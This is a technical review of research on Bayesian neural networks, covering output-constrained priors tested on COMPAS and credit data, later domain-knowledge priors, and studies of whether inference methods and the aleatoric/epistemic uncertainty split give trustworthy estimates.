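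Another test used COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The network learned to predict which of 6,172 defendants COMPAS had labelled high-risk. To counter racial bias in those labels, the team added a probabilistic constraint that the probability of a high-risk label should be 1 for people who had reoffended within two years and 0 for everyone else.

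| | BNN, race included | OC-BNN, race included | BNN, race left out | OC-BNN, race left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American defendants labelled high-risk | 0.355 | 0.335 | 0.309 | 0.203 |
| Other defendants labelled high-risk | 0.108 | 0.306 | 0.123 | 0.156 |
| Accuracy | 0.837 | 0.708 | 0.835 | 0.734 |

With race included, the gap between the groups nearly disappeared, mainly because the OC-BNN labelled almost three times as many of the other defendants high-risk. The fall in accuracy is hard to interpret because the labels are COMPAS's own, and disagreeing with them may be an improvement. The team also measured accuracy on the training data, so the figures are weak evidence of how the model would perform on new defendants.

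The rule does not require equal shares either. Counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the source of the data, imply that about 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested within two years. A network that followed the rule exactly would reproduce that gap. It would also label about 46% of all defendants high-risk, whereas the OC-BNN labelled about a third. The nearly equal shares therefore look like a compromise between the rule and the biased labels, and a different balance between the two could have produced a different gap.

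*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica misapplied its two-year cutoff in the reoffending data, which left more than 40% too many reoffenders in the dataset and inflated the reoffending rates. The rule also depends on what a defendant did later, so the network needs that outcome as an input, which a court scoring a new defendant would not have.

The credit test covered adults under 35, who tend to have short credit histories. The network predicted financial distress using inputs that included how much of their available credit people were using. The team measured "effort of recourse", the average difference in credit use between young people with a bad prediction and those with a good one. It was 0.287 in the real outcomes, 0.419 for an ordinary BNN and 0.529 for a BNN trained without young adults. A rule to predict "no distress" for young adults even when their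 credit use was high lowered it to 0.379. With the rule, accuracy on the whole test set was 0.895, slightly above the BNN's 0.890. However, only about 1,500 of the 10,000 people in that set were under 35, so the overall figure could hide worse predictions for the group the rule was meant to help. High credit use is associated with financial distress in these data, and the rule conflicts with that pattern.

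### Why the prior gives no guarantee

An OC-BNN makes violations less likely but cannot rule them out. A Gaussian score is never exactly zero, so a network that badly breaks the rule keeps a little prior probability. The score also covers only the T sampled inputs, and the inference algorithm only approximates the posterior. A prior could in theory give violations zero probability, but Yang and colleagues say this makes inference numerically unstable, especially for gradient-based methods.

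Their remedy is rejection sampling, which draws weight settings from the posterior and discards any that break the rule. They tried this on a problem with one input, where the rule forbade outputs between 1 and 2.5 over part of the range. All 100 settings from the ordinary BNN broke the rule, leaving none to make predictions. Only 4% of the OC-BNN's settings broke it, even though its prior had used just five sampled inputs. The prior thus makes rejection sampling practical. But the method's reliability depends on how well each network is checked for violations. Checking is easy with one input but much harder with the eight measurements in the clinical task, where a grid with ten values for each would have 100 million points.

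In the published reviews of *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks*, one reviewer said both priors were essentially regularisation, the common practice of adding a penalty during training, and asked for an upper bound on ε. Another considered the lack of comparison with other constraint methods a major drawback. The final paper includes neither the bound nor the comparison. The team acknowledges the resemblance to regularisation but replies that nobody had shown the idea would work for BNNs on real problems and still give sensible uncertainty.

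### Wrong rules, missed inputs and contrary data

One of the team's demonstrations uses a false rule. In the 2019 paper, the training points for one example come from the curve y = −x⁴ + 3x² + 1, which stays between 1 and 1.3 when x is between −0.3 and 0.3. The rule required outputs between 2.5 and 3 there. The OC-BNN's predictions followed the rule, and its uncertainty shrank sharply around values that were wrong by more than 1. The team meant the example to show that the network can follow a very restrictive rule, but it also shows that a narrow prediction from an OC-BNN may reflect the expert's confidence rather than any data. The team recognises that experts could make mistakes or even write malicious rules, and recommends publishing the rules so that others can review them. Reviewers could catch some errors this way, but they would miss a false rule that everyone in their field believes.

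A more technical problem is that the T sampled inputs may miss part of the region, and the prior does nothing directly to enforce the rule there. The number of samples needed also grows with the number of measurements in each input. The team replies that sampling inputs is still far easier than sampling weights, that statisticians have better methods than drawing points uniformly, and that users should run robustness checks. This is reasonable when each input has eight or ten measurements, but the team did not test the method on images or other inputs with thousands of them.

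Data can also outweigh a correct rule. In the earlier example, five sampled inputs favoured an output of 1.2 over 2.0 by 14,800 to 1. Suppose real measurements in the same region are 2.0, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. Each measurement favours the network that outputs 2.0 by about 3.6 to 1, so eight are enough to reverse the preference. The clinical test that kept the cases covered by the rule had about 173,000 of them. Yang and colleagues think Bayesian inference should work this way. This is useful if the rule is only roughly true, but it is a serious weakness if the rule is there for safety, because records of past bad practice could override it.

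### Later priors built from domain knowledge

The closest successor is the method in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors* by Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024), who describe the OC-BNN as a special case of their framework. The user writes a loss φ that measures how badly a network violates some piece of knowledge at a given input. The method scores each network by exp(−φ²/2τ²) at many unlabelled inputs, where τ sets the strictness, and fits a Gaussian distribution over weights to these scores. Unlike independent Gaussians, this distribution can represent some of the dependence between weights. A loss can also express knowledge that is awkward to state as a set of allowed outputs, such as "ignore the background of the image".

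Sam and colleagues repeated the intensive-care task with the 2020 rules on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database. Before training on labelled cases, networks drawn from their prior had an average violation loss of 0.0006, compared with 0.287 for an ordinary prior. After training on 2,000 labelled cases, the losses were 0.1619 and 0.1624, a difference no larger than the standard error of either. The researchers had split one pool of patients at random into training and test sets, so the training data covered the same kinds of patients as the rules. This matches the 2019 result when covered cases were kept in the training data, and suggests that the large improvement in 2020 depended on removing them.

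They also ran the comparison that the NeurIPS reviewer had wanted, between a prior and a plain penalty added during training. One task was DecoyMNIST, a set of digit images with a misleading patch in the background, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez had introduced in 2017. The prior reduced reliance on the background to 0.44, from 1.06 for an ordinary BNN, but a single non-Bayesian network with a penalty reached 0.13 with similar accuracy. On a simulated pendulum, the prior had the lowest violations (0.0025, against 0.0043 for an ensemble of penalised networks), but the ensemble's predictions were about ten times more accurate. The argument for the prior is therefore more about convenience than performance. A user can learn it once and then draw many networks from it. Sam and colleagues also showed how to transfer it to a network of a different size, whereas the amortized prior of 2020 fits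 only the network it was trained for.

*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) adds a final layer that corrects the network's output so that it always satisfies the constraint, even far from the training data. An OC-BNN lacks this guarantee, but the HardNet network is not Bayesian and does not estimate epistemic uncertainty.

*Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona, 2026) combines a similar correction with a BNN. Suppose a network predicts a battery's total heat as 10 and its two components as 4 and 5, all with variance 1, although the components must add up to the total. The method treats this rule as an extra measurement, which shifts each number by a third, to 9.67, 4.33 and 5.33, and reduces each variance to 0.67. The correction applies at every input, so T doesn't have to be chosen, and a tolerance r weakens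 the correction if the rule holds only approximately.

On simulated battery data, the typical violation fell by more than two orders of magnitude for a voltage rule and more than four for the heat rule, with comparable accuracy. Marsh and colleagues also say that the model learns from the data how strictly to apply each rule, but their results support this only for the voltage rule. For the heat rule, the logarithm of r barely changed in training, from an assumed mean of −2 and standard deviation of 1 to −1.99 and 1.00. The method handles only linear equalities, so it could not express rules such as "treat if blood pressure is below 65" or a forbidden range of joint angles.

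A separate line of work puts the prior directly on the functions a network can compute. In *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025) adjust the network's activation functions until its outputs behave like draws from a chosen distribution over functions. *laplax* (2025), a software library for approximate Bayesian inference, lets users specify a Gaussian process as the prior. These tools suit beliefs about the general shape of a curve, such as that it is smooth or repeats every year. When an expert instead knows what must or must not happen under particular conditions, an output constraint is a better fit and is easier to explain to someone with no training in statistics.

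## 2019–2026: testing whether the uncertainty estimates can be trusted

Splitting a prediction's uncertainty, or building in an expert's rule, is useful only if the network's approximate posterior is close to the true one. On an undated home page, Doshi-Velez says one of the group's research questions is how to build models and inference techniques that "behave in expected and desired ways". Several of the group's studies since 2019 describe cases where popular techniques don't behave this way.

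### Ten inference methods against HMC

Yao, Pan and colleagues, with Doshi-Velez as the last of four authors, compared ten ways of estimating uncertainty against HMC in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (2019). The problems had only one or two inputs and the networks were small, so HMC could run for 50,000 iterations and serve as the reference.

A method can score a high log-likelihood on test data without finding the true posterior, though researchers often treat a high score as a sign that it has. In one task, the data followed the curve y = 0.1x³ plus noise, with no training points between −1 and 1. Probabilistic backpropagation, a fast approximate method, made the same average predictions as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) but had far too little uncertainty in the gap. Its test log-likelihood was better, at −0.25 against −0.42 for HMC.

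This happened because the prior allowed much wilder curves than the real one. Under that prior, a wide band of uncertainty in the gap was correct, but the real curve happened to run close to the average prediction. Suppose the correct standard deviation in the gap is 2 and a faulty method gives 0.5. The faulty method's log-likelihood is 1.4 higher than the correct method's if an outcome falls exactly on the predicted average, but 15.5 lower if the outcome is 3 away.

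The log-likelihood therefore depends both on whether the model suits the data and on whether the inference method has computed that model's posterior correctly. A model with a bad prior can score higher with faulty inference than with correct inference if the two errors happen to cancel.

For a second task, the team chose a curve whose variation matched the prior and left only two training points in the middle of the range. The table shows HMC and five of the ten methods. Coverage is the share of test outcomes that fell inside a method's 95% intervals.

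| Method | Coverage | Average interval width | Prediction error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.86 | 1.79 | 0.85 | −1.40 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 0.86 | 2.62 | 1.18 | −1.27 |
| Ensemble | 0.84 | 1.50 | 0.90 | −6.65 |
| Black-box α | 0.78 | 6.57 | 1.86 | −5.41 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.46 | 1.67 | 2.33 | −41.12 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 0.32 | 0.81 | 2.92 | −106.78 |

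Probabilistic backpropagation, which had beaten HMC on the first task, did very badly on this one. Bayes by Backprop, a standard mean-field method, had intervals almost as wide as HMC's on average, but they contained fewer than half of the outcomes, partly because its predictions were much less accurate. The scores reflected the quality of the uncertainty estimates better than on the first task, but still not reliably. Stochastic-gradient HMC, which estimates its steps from small batches of data, scored slightly above HMC on log-likelihood although its intervals were nearly 50% wider. The ensemble did well, but Yao and colleagues warn that ensembles work only when their members happen to settle on different solutions.

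They add that tests based on active learning have the same weakness. This applies to the 2018 experiments of Depeweg and colleagues, which support ranking inputs by epistemic uncertainty but do not show that the uncertainty values were correct.

*Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* (Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a comparison of several models for medical decision support. All the models ranked patients equally well and gave well-calibrated probabilities on familiar cases. But the ensembles and mean-field BNNs gave systematically biased estimates of epistemic uncertainty, while models that explicitly account for an input's distance from the training data did better.

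### When the weights absorb the noise

In a paper first posted in 2019, Yacoby and colleagues showed that the BNN with latent variables is non-identifiable, meaning that different parameter settings explain the observed data equally well. In their simplest case, the network has one hidden node and, for positive values, computes W(x + z). When x = 1, the output is 4 if W = 2 and z = 1, but also if W = 4 and z = 0. For a new case with x = 1 and z = 0, the first value of W predicts 2 and the second predicts 4.

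The same trade works for a whole dataset at once. For any non-zero C, replacing W with W/C and each z with

ẑ = (C − 1)x + Cz

leaves every output unchanged. With C = 0.5, W = 2 becomes 4 and ẑ = −0.5x + 0.5z. Since ẑ now contains x, it is no longer independent noise.

The prior on z can favour the wrong explanation. Suppose x has mean square 2 and z has variance 1. Because x and z are independent, the mean square of ẑ is 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. The altered values are therefore smaller on average than the real ones, and a Gaussian prior centred on zero favours small values. Each data point adds an average of (1 − 0.75)/2 = 0.125 to the log-probability of the wrong explanation relative to the correct one. A standard Gaussian prior on W penalises W = 4 by (16 − 4)/2 = 6, but only once. After about 48 data points, the wrong explanation has the higher log-probability, and the difference keeps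 growing as data are added.

Yacoby and colleagues prove that this happens for any bounded prior on W if the mean square of x exceeds the variance of z. As the amount of data grows, the probability that some wrong combination is more probable than the true one approaches 1. A second theorem extends the result to networks with one hidden layer. Both theorems are about the mode of the joint posterior, the most probable combination of the weights and all the z values.

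Predictions do not use that single combination, however. They average over z, and this can reverse the result. In the example, if the output noise is small, doubling W halves the range of z values that fit each observation. This costs the wrong explanation log 2, or about 0.69, per data point, which outweighs its gain of 0.125. An exact average over z would therefore still favour W = 2. Whether the predictive distribution converges to the truth in general is a question that Yacoby and colleagues leave open. (One sentence after the second theorem does call the predictive distribution biased, but their discussion treats the matter as unsettled.)

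Exact averaging is infeasible for most networks, so the bias can still cause harm in practice. On data with two-peaked noise, the team ran mean-field inference from several starting points, including the true parameters and the joint mode. In four of five datasets, starting from the joint mode gave the highest value of the objective that variational inference maximises, yet the resulting models placed probability where there were no data. A better optimiser would not have helped, because the worse models scored higher on the objective.

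### Keeping the noise independent

The wrong solutions break the model's assumptions that z is independent of x and that the z values as a whole follow their prior. One can fail without the other. For example, if the model takes a set of Gaussian z values and pairs the small ones with small x values, they still follow the prior but are no longer independent of x.

The remedy that Yacoby and colleagues propose is Noise-Constrained Approximate Inference (NCAI). It first trains an ordinary network and uses its weights as a starting point, with the mean of every z set to 0, so that the weights have to explain the main trend before z can memorise the data. It then runs mean-field inference with two penalties:

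loss = −ELBO + λ₁ I(x; z) + λ₂ D(q(z), p(z)).

The ELBO is the usual objective of variational inference, I measures the dependence between x and z, and D measures how far the inferred z values, taken together, are from their prior. The method approximates both I and D because the exact quantities are hard to optimise.

On a synthetic dataset named after Depeweg, NCAI cut the estimated dependence between x and z from 0.428 to 0.032. The test log-likelihood rose from −2.342 to −1.973, so the model gave a typical outcome about 45% more probability. Without NCAI, the BNN+LV did slightly worse than an ordinary BNN with no z (−2.306). The results were identical with both penalties set to zero, so the whole gain on this dataset came from the better starting point. The penalties did help on data with skewed noise, raising the log-likelihood from −1.481 to −1.426.

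NCAI also separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty more accurately than the unconstrained mean-field version. Its aleatoric uncertainty was high where the outcomes varied most, and its epistemic uncertainty was high near the edges of the data, as with HMC.

NCAI had a higher log-likelihood than the unconstrained BNN+LV on all six real datasets, though the difference was very small on one. It had the best log-likelihood overall on every dataset except Energy Efficiency, where an ordinary BNN scored 1.281, compared with 0.898 for NCAI and 0.573 for the unconstrained BNN+LV. But the BNN's 95% intervals covered only about 80% of the outcomes there, while NCAI's covered about 94%. As in Yao and colleagues' first task, the model with the best log-likelihood had too little uncertainty.

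These tests compared NCAI with mean-field variational inference, whose weakness Depeweg and colleagues had already found. They did not include the α = 1 method that Depeweg and colleagues used in 2018, so they do not show whether NCAI would beat it. Using α = 1 does not remove the non-identifiability, which comes from the model. Yacoby and colleagues describe NCAI as an extension of their theory, not as a method ready for safety-critical use.

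### Wide networks that ignore the data

Mean-field inference can also fail in an ordinary BNN simply because its layers are wide. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022), Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, with Doshi-Velez again as last author, proved that the best mean-field approximation's predictions approach those of the prior as the number of units per layer grows. The true posterior continues to fit the data at any width.

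The theorem holds for fully connected networks of any depth and for any fixed dataset, under three main conditions. The weights have independent standard Gaussian priors, with each layer's output scaled down according to its width. The noise is Gaussian with constant variance. The activation function, such as tanh, is odd (φ(−a) = −φ(a)) and has a bounded slope.

Mean-field inference balances the fit to the data against a penalty for moving the weights away from their prior. With an odd activation function, the hidden units and the output weights both average to zero under the prior, and the approximation has to move both averages away from zero to shift the average prediction. For a network with one hidden layer of M units, the paper's bound implies that shifting the prediction by 1 at x = 1 adds a penalty of at least 1.06√M, which is about 11 for 100 units and 106 for 10,000. But the benefit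 of fitting a given dataset has an upper limit that does not depend on M, so in a wide enough network the best approximation stays close to the prior.

In one experiment, the team trained networks on two data points with outcomes of −1 and 1. With more than about 1,000 hidden units, the networks' average prediction was within roughly 0.01 of zero, the prior's average. On two real datasets and several synthetic ones, the error on test data rose as the networks got wider.

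The bounds are too loose to predict the failure at commonly used widths, although in the experiments it appeared in much narrower networks than the bounds required. The theorem also does not extend to ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative values to zero. Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset that a very wide ReLU network could fit, but on their other datasets, wider ReLU networks still fitted worse. They advise great care with mean-field inference even in narrower networks.

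A very wide network remains as uncertain as if it had seen no data. This is the opposite of the problem in Yao and colleagues' tests, where mean-field inference was overconfident in regions with little data.

### Does the entropy split measure ignorance?

Outside critics have questioned whether the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would mean what people think it does, even with a perfect posterior. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) examines the entropy version of the split, in which the epistemic part is the mutual information between the output and the weights.

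Someone who knows nothing about a coin's probability of heads might consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The total uncertainty about the next toss is then 1 bit, but the split assigns 0.72 bits to the aleatoric part and only 0.28 to the epistemic part. If the person instead knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, and considers both equally likely, the epistemic part is the full 1 bit, even though this person knows more. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information, the measure used for the epistemic part, measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

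They also object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Before any data arrive, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share the same scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even if the coin is fair. In their view, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives at best a lower bound on the real noise.

In their image experiments, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty usually fell as the training set grew, although the noise in the data had not changed. They also tested two kinds of model on shapes that were absent from the training data. One kind assigned nearly all the extra uncertainty to the epistemic part, while the other raised both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates.

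The coin example is a strong objection to reading mutual information as a measure of how little a model knows, but a weaker one to using it in active learning, as Depeweg and colleagues did. One toss of the two-headed or two-tailed coin shows which kind it is, while one toss of the completely unknown coin reveals only 0.28 bits about its bias. Mutual information captures this difference, which is what matters when choosing the next measurement.

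Bickford Smith and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They treat the two parts as estimates of what would happen with unlimited data, and show that these estimates can be poor. More tosses of the unknown coin will eventually remove the full one bit of uncertainty if it has two heads and none if it is fair, yet the epistemic estimate at the start is 0.28 in both cases. In simple models that they could solve exactly, mutual information was closer to the knowledge gained about the parameters from one more observation than to the long-run fall in predictive uncertainty. Active learning usually collects a few points at a time, which may explain why mutual information works well there.

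Young separately criticises ensembles, which many practitioners use to estimate epistemic uncertainty. In one setting Young analyses, every member fits the training data exactly, and their disagreement comes from their random starting weights. Doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the variance, although the data are the same. In another setting, training pushes all members towards the same predictor, so their disagreement falls to zero even though epistemic uncertainty remains.

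Some replies to Wimmer and colleagues keep probability but change the measure. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) measures uncertainty separately for each class, so variance can replace entropy. This fixes one of the faults they identified, that mutual information can differ between equally wide ranges of probability. Mutual information is 0.04 if the probability of heads lies anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, but 0.08 if it lies between 0.45 and 0.85. The variance is 0.013 for both. But variance does not fix the main coin example, since it is also higher for the two-headed or two-tailed coin (0.25) than for the completely unknown one (0.083).

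*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) represents epistemic uncertainty with possibility theory, which gives each hypothesis a degree of plausibility between 0 and 1. The plausibility of a set of hypotheses is the highest value among them, not the sum. Total ignorance gives every hypothesis a 1, which distinguishes it from knowing that all outcomes are equally probable. The method matched or beat comparable predictors on the paper's benchmarks.

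### Newer methods for separating the two

Researchers have continued to build on the distinction despite the criticism. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yi and Bessa, 2026) cites the 2018 paper by Depeweg and colleagues as a reason to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Its method trains three networks in sequence. The first learns the average outcome, the second learns the noise from the first one's squared errors, and the third is a BNN that treats the learned noise as fixed and estimates the epistemic uncertainty. Like NCAI, the method fits the main trend before it models the noise.

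Errors in the first network can still be mistaken for noise. If its prediction is wrong by 1 where the true noise variance is 1, the squared errors average 2 instead of 1. To correct this, the method can repeat the last two steps using the BNN's improved average. The method assumes Gaussian noise, so unlike the BNN+LV it cannot represent an outcome distribution with two peaks. Yi and Bessa also created a dataset from simulations of deforming materials. Its true noise is known, so unlike most real datasets, it allows a direct test of the aleatoric estimates.

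Noisy data and scarce data can also produce the same epistemic uncertainty. For example, an average of 4 measurements with noise variance 1 has a variance of 0.25, and so does an average of 16 measurements with noise variance 4. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) adapts two classical statistical estimators to show how much of a network's epistemic uncertainty comes from each cause.

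*JUCAL* adjusts the two parts after an ensemble of classifiers has been trained. It uses two constants. The first makes every member more or less confident, and the second stretches or shrinks the differences between members. Suppose two members give log-odds of 1 and 3 for a diagnosis, for an average probability of 84%. Doubling their distance from the mean of 2 changes the log-odds to 0 and 4 and lowers the average probability to 74%. If both members had given 2, the probability would have stayed at 88%, so the second constant acts mainly where the members disagree.

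On text-classification tasks, JUCAL reduced the negative log-likelihood by up to 15%, and a JUCAL-calibrated ensemble of 5 models could outperform conventionally calibrated ensembles of up to 50. JUCAL sets both constants by maximising the log-likelihood on held-out data, which improves the combined prediction but doesn't prove that either part is correct on its own.

Other researchers have applied the distinction to individual patients. *EviDep* (2026) estimates the severity of depression and gives both uncertainties for each case. In one case, it predicted a score of 28.9 when the true score was 34, with an epistemic uncertainty of 124.2 and an aleatoric uncertainty of 6.1. In three others, the epistemic uncertainty was between 9.1 and 21.4. A clinician could treat the first prediction with more caution, but four cases are too few to show how reliable such a warning is. The network also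 learns to output its epistemic uncertainty directly, and Young cites a 2022 proof that minimising a loss does not push a network towards faithful estimates of this uncertainty.
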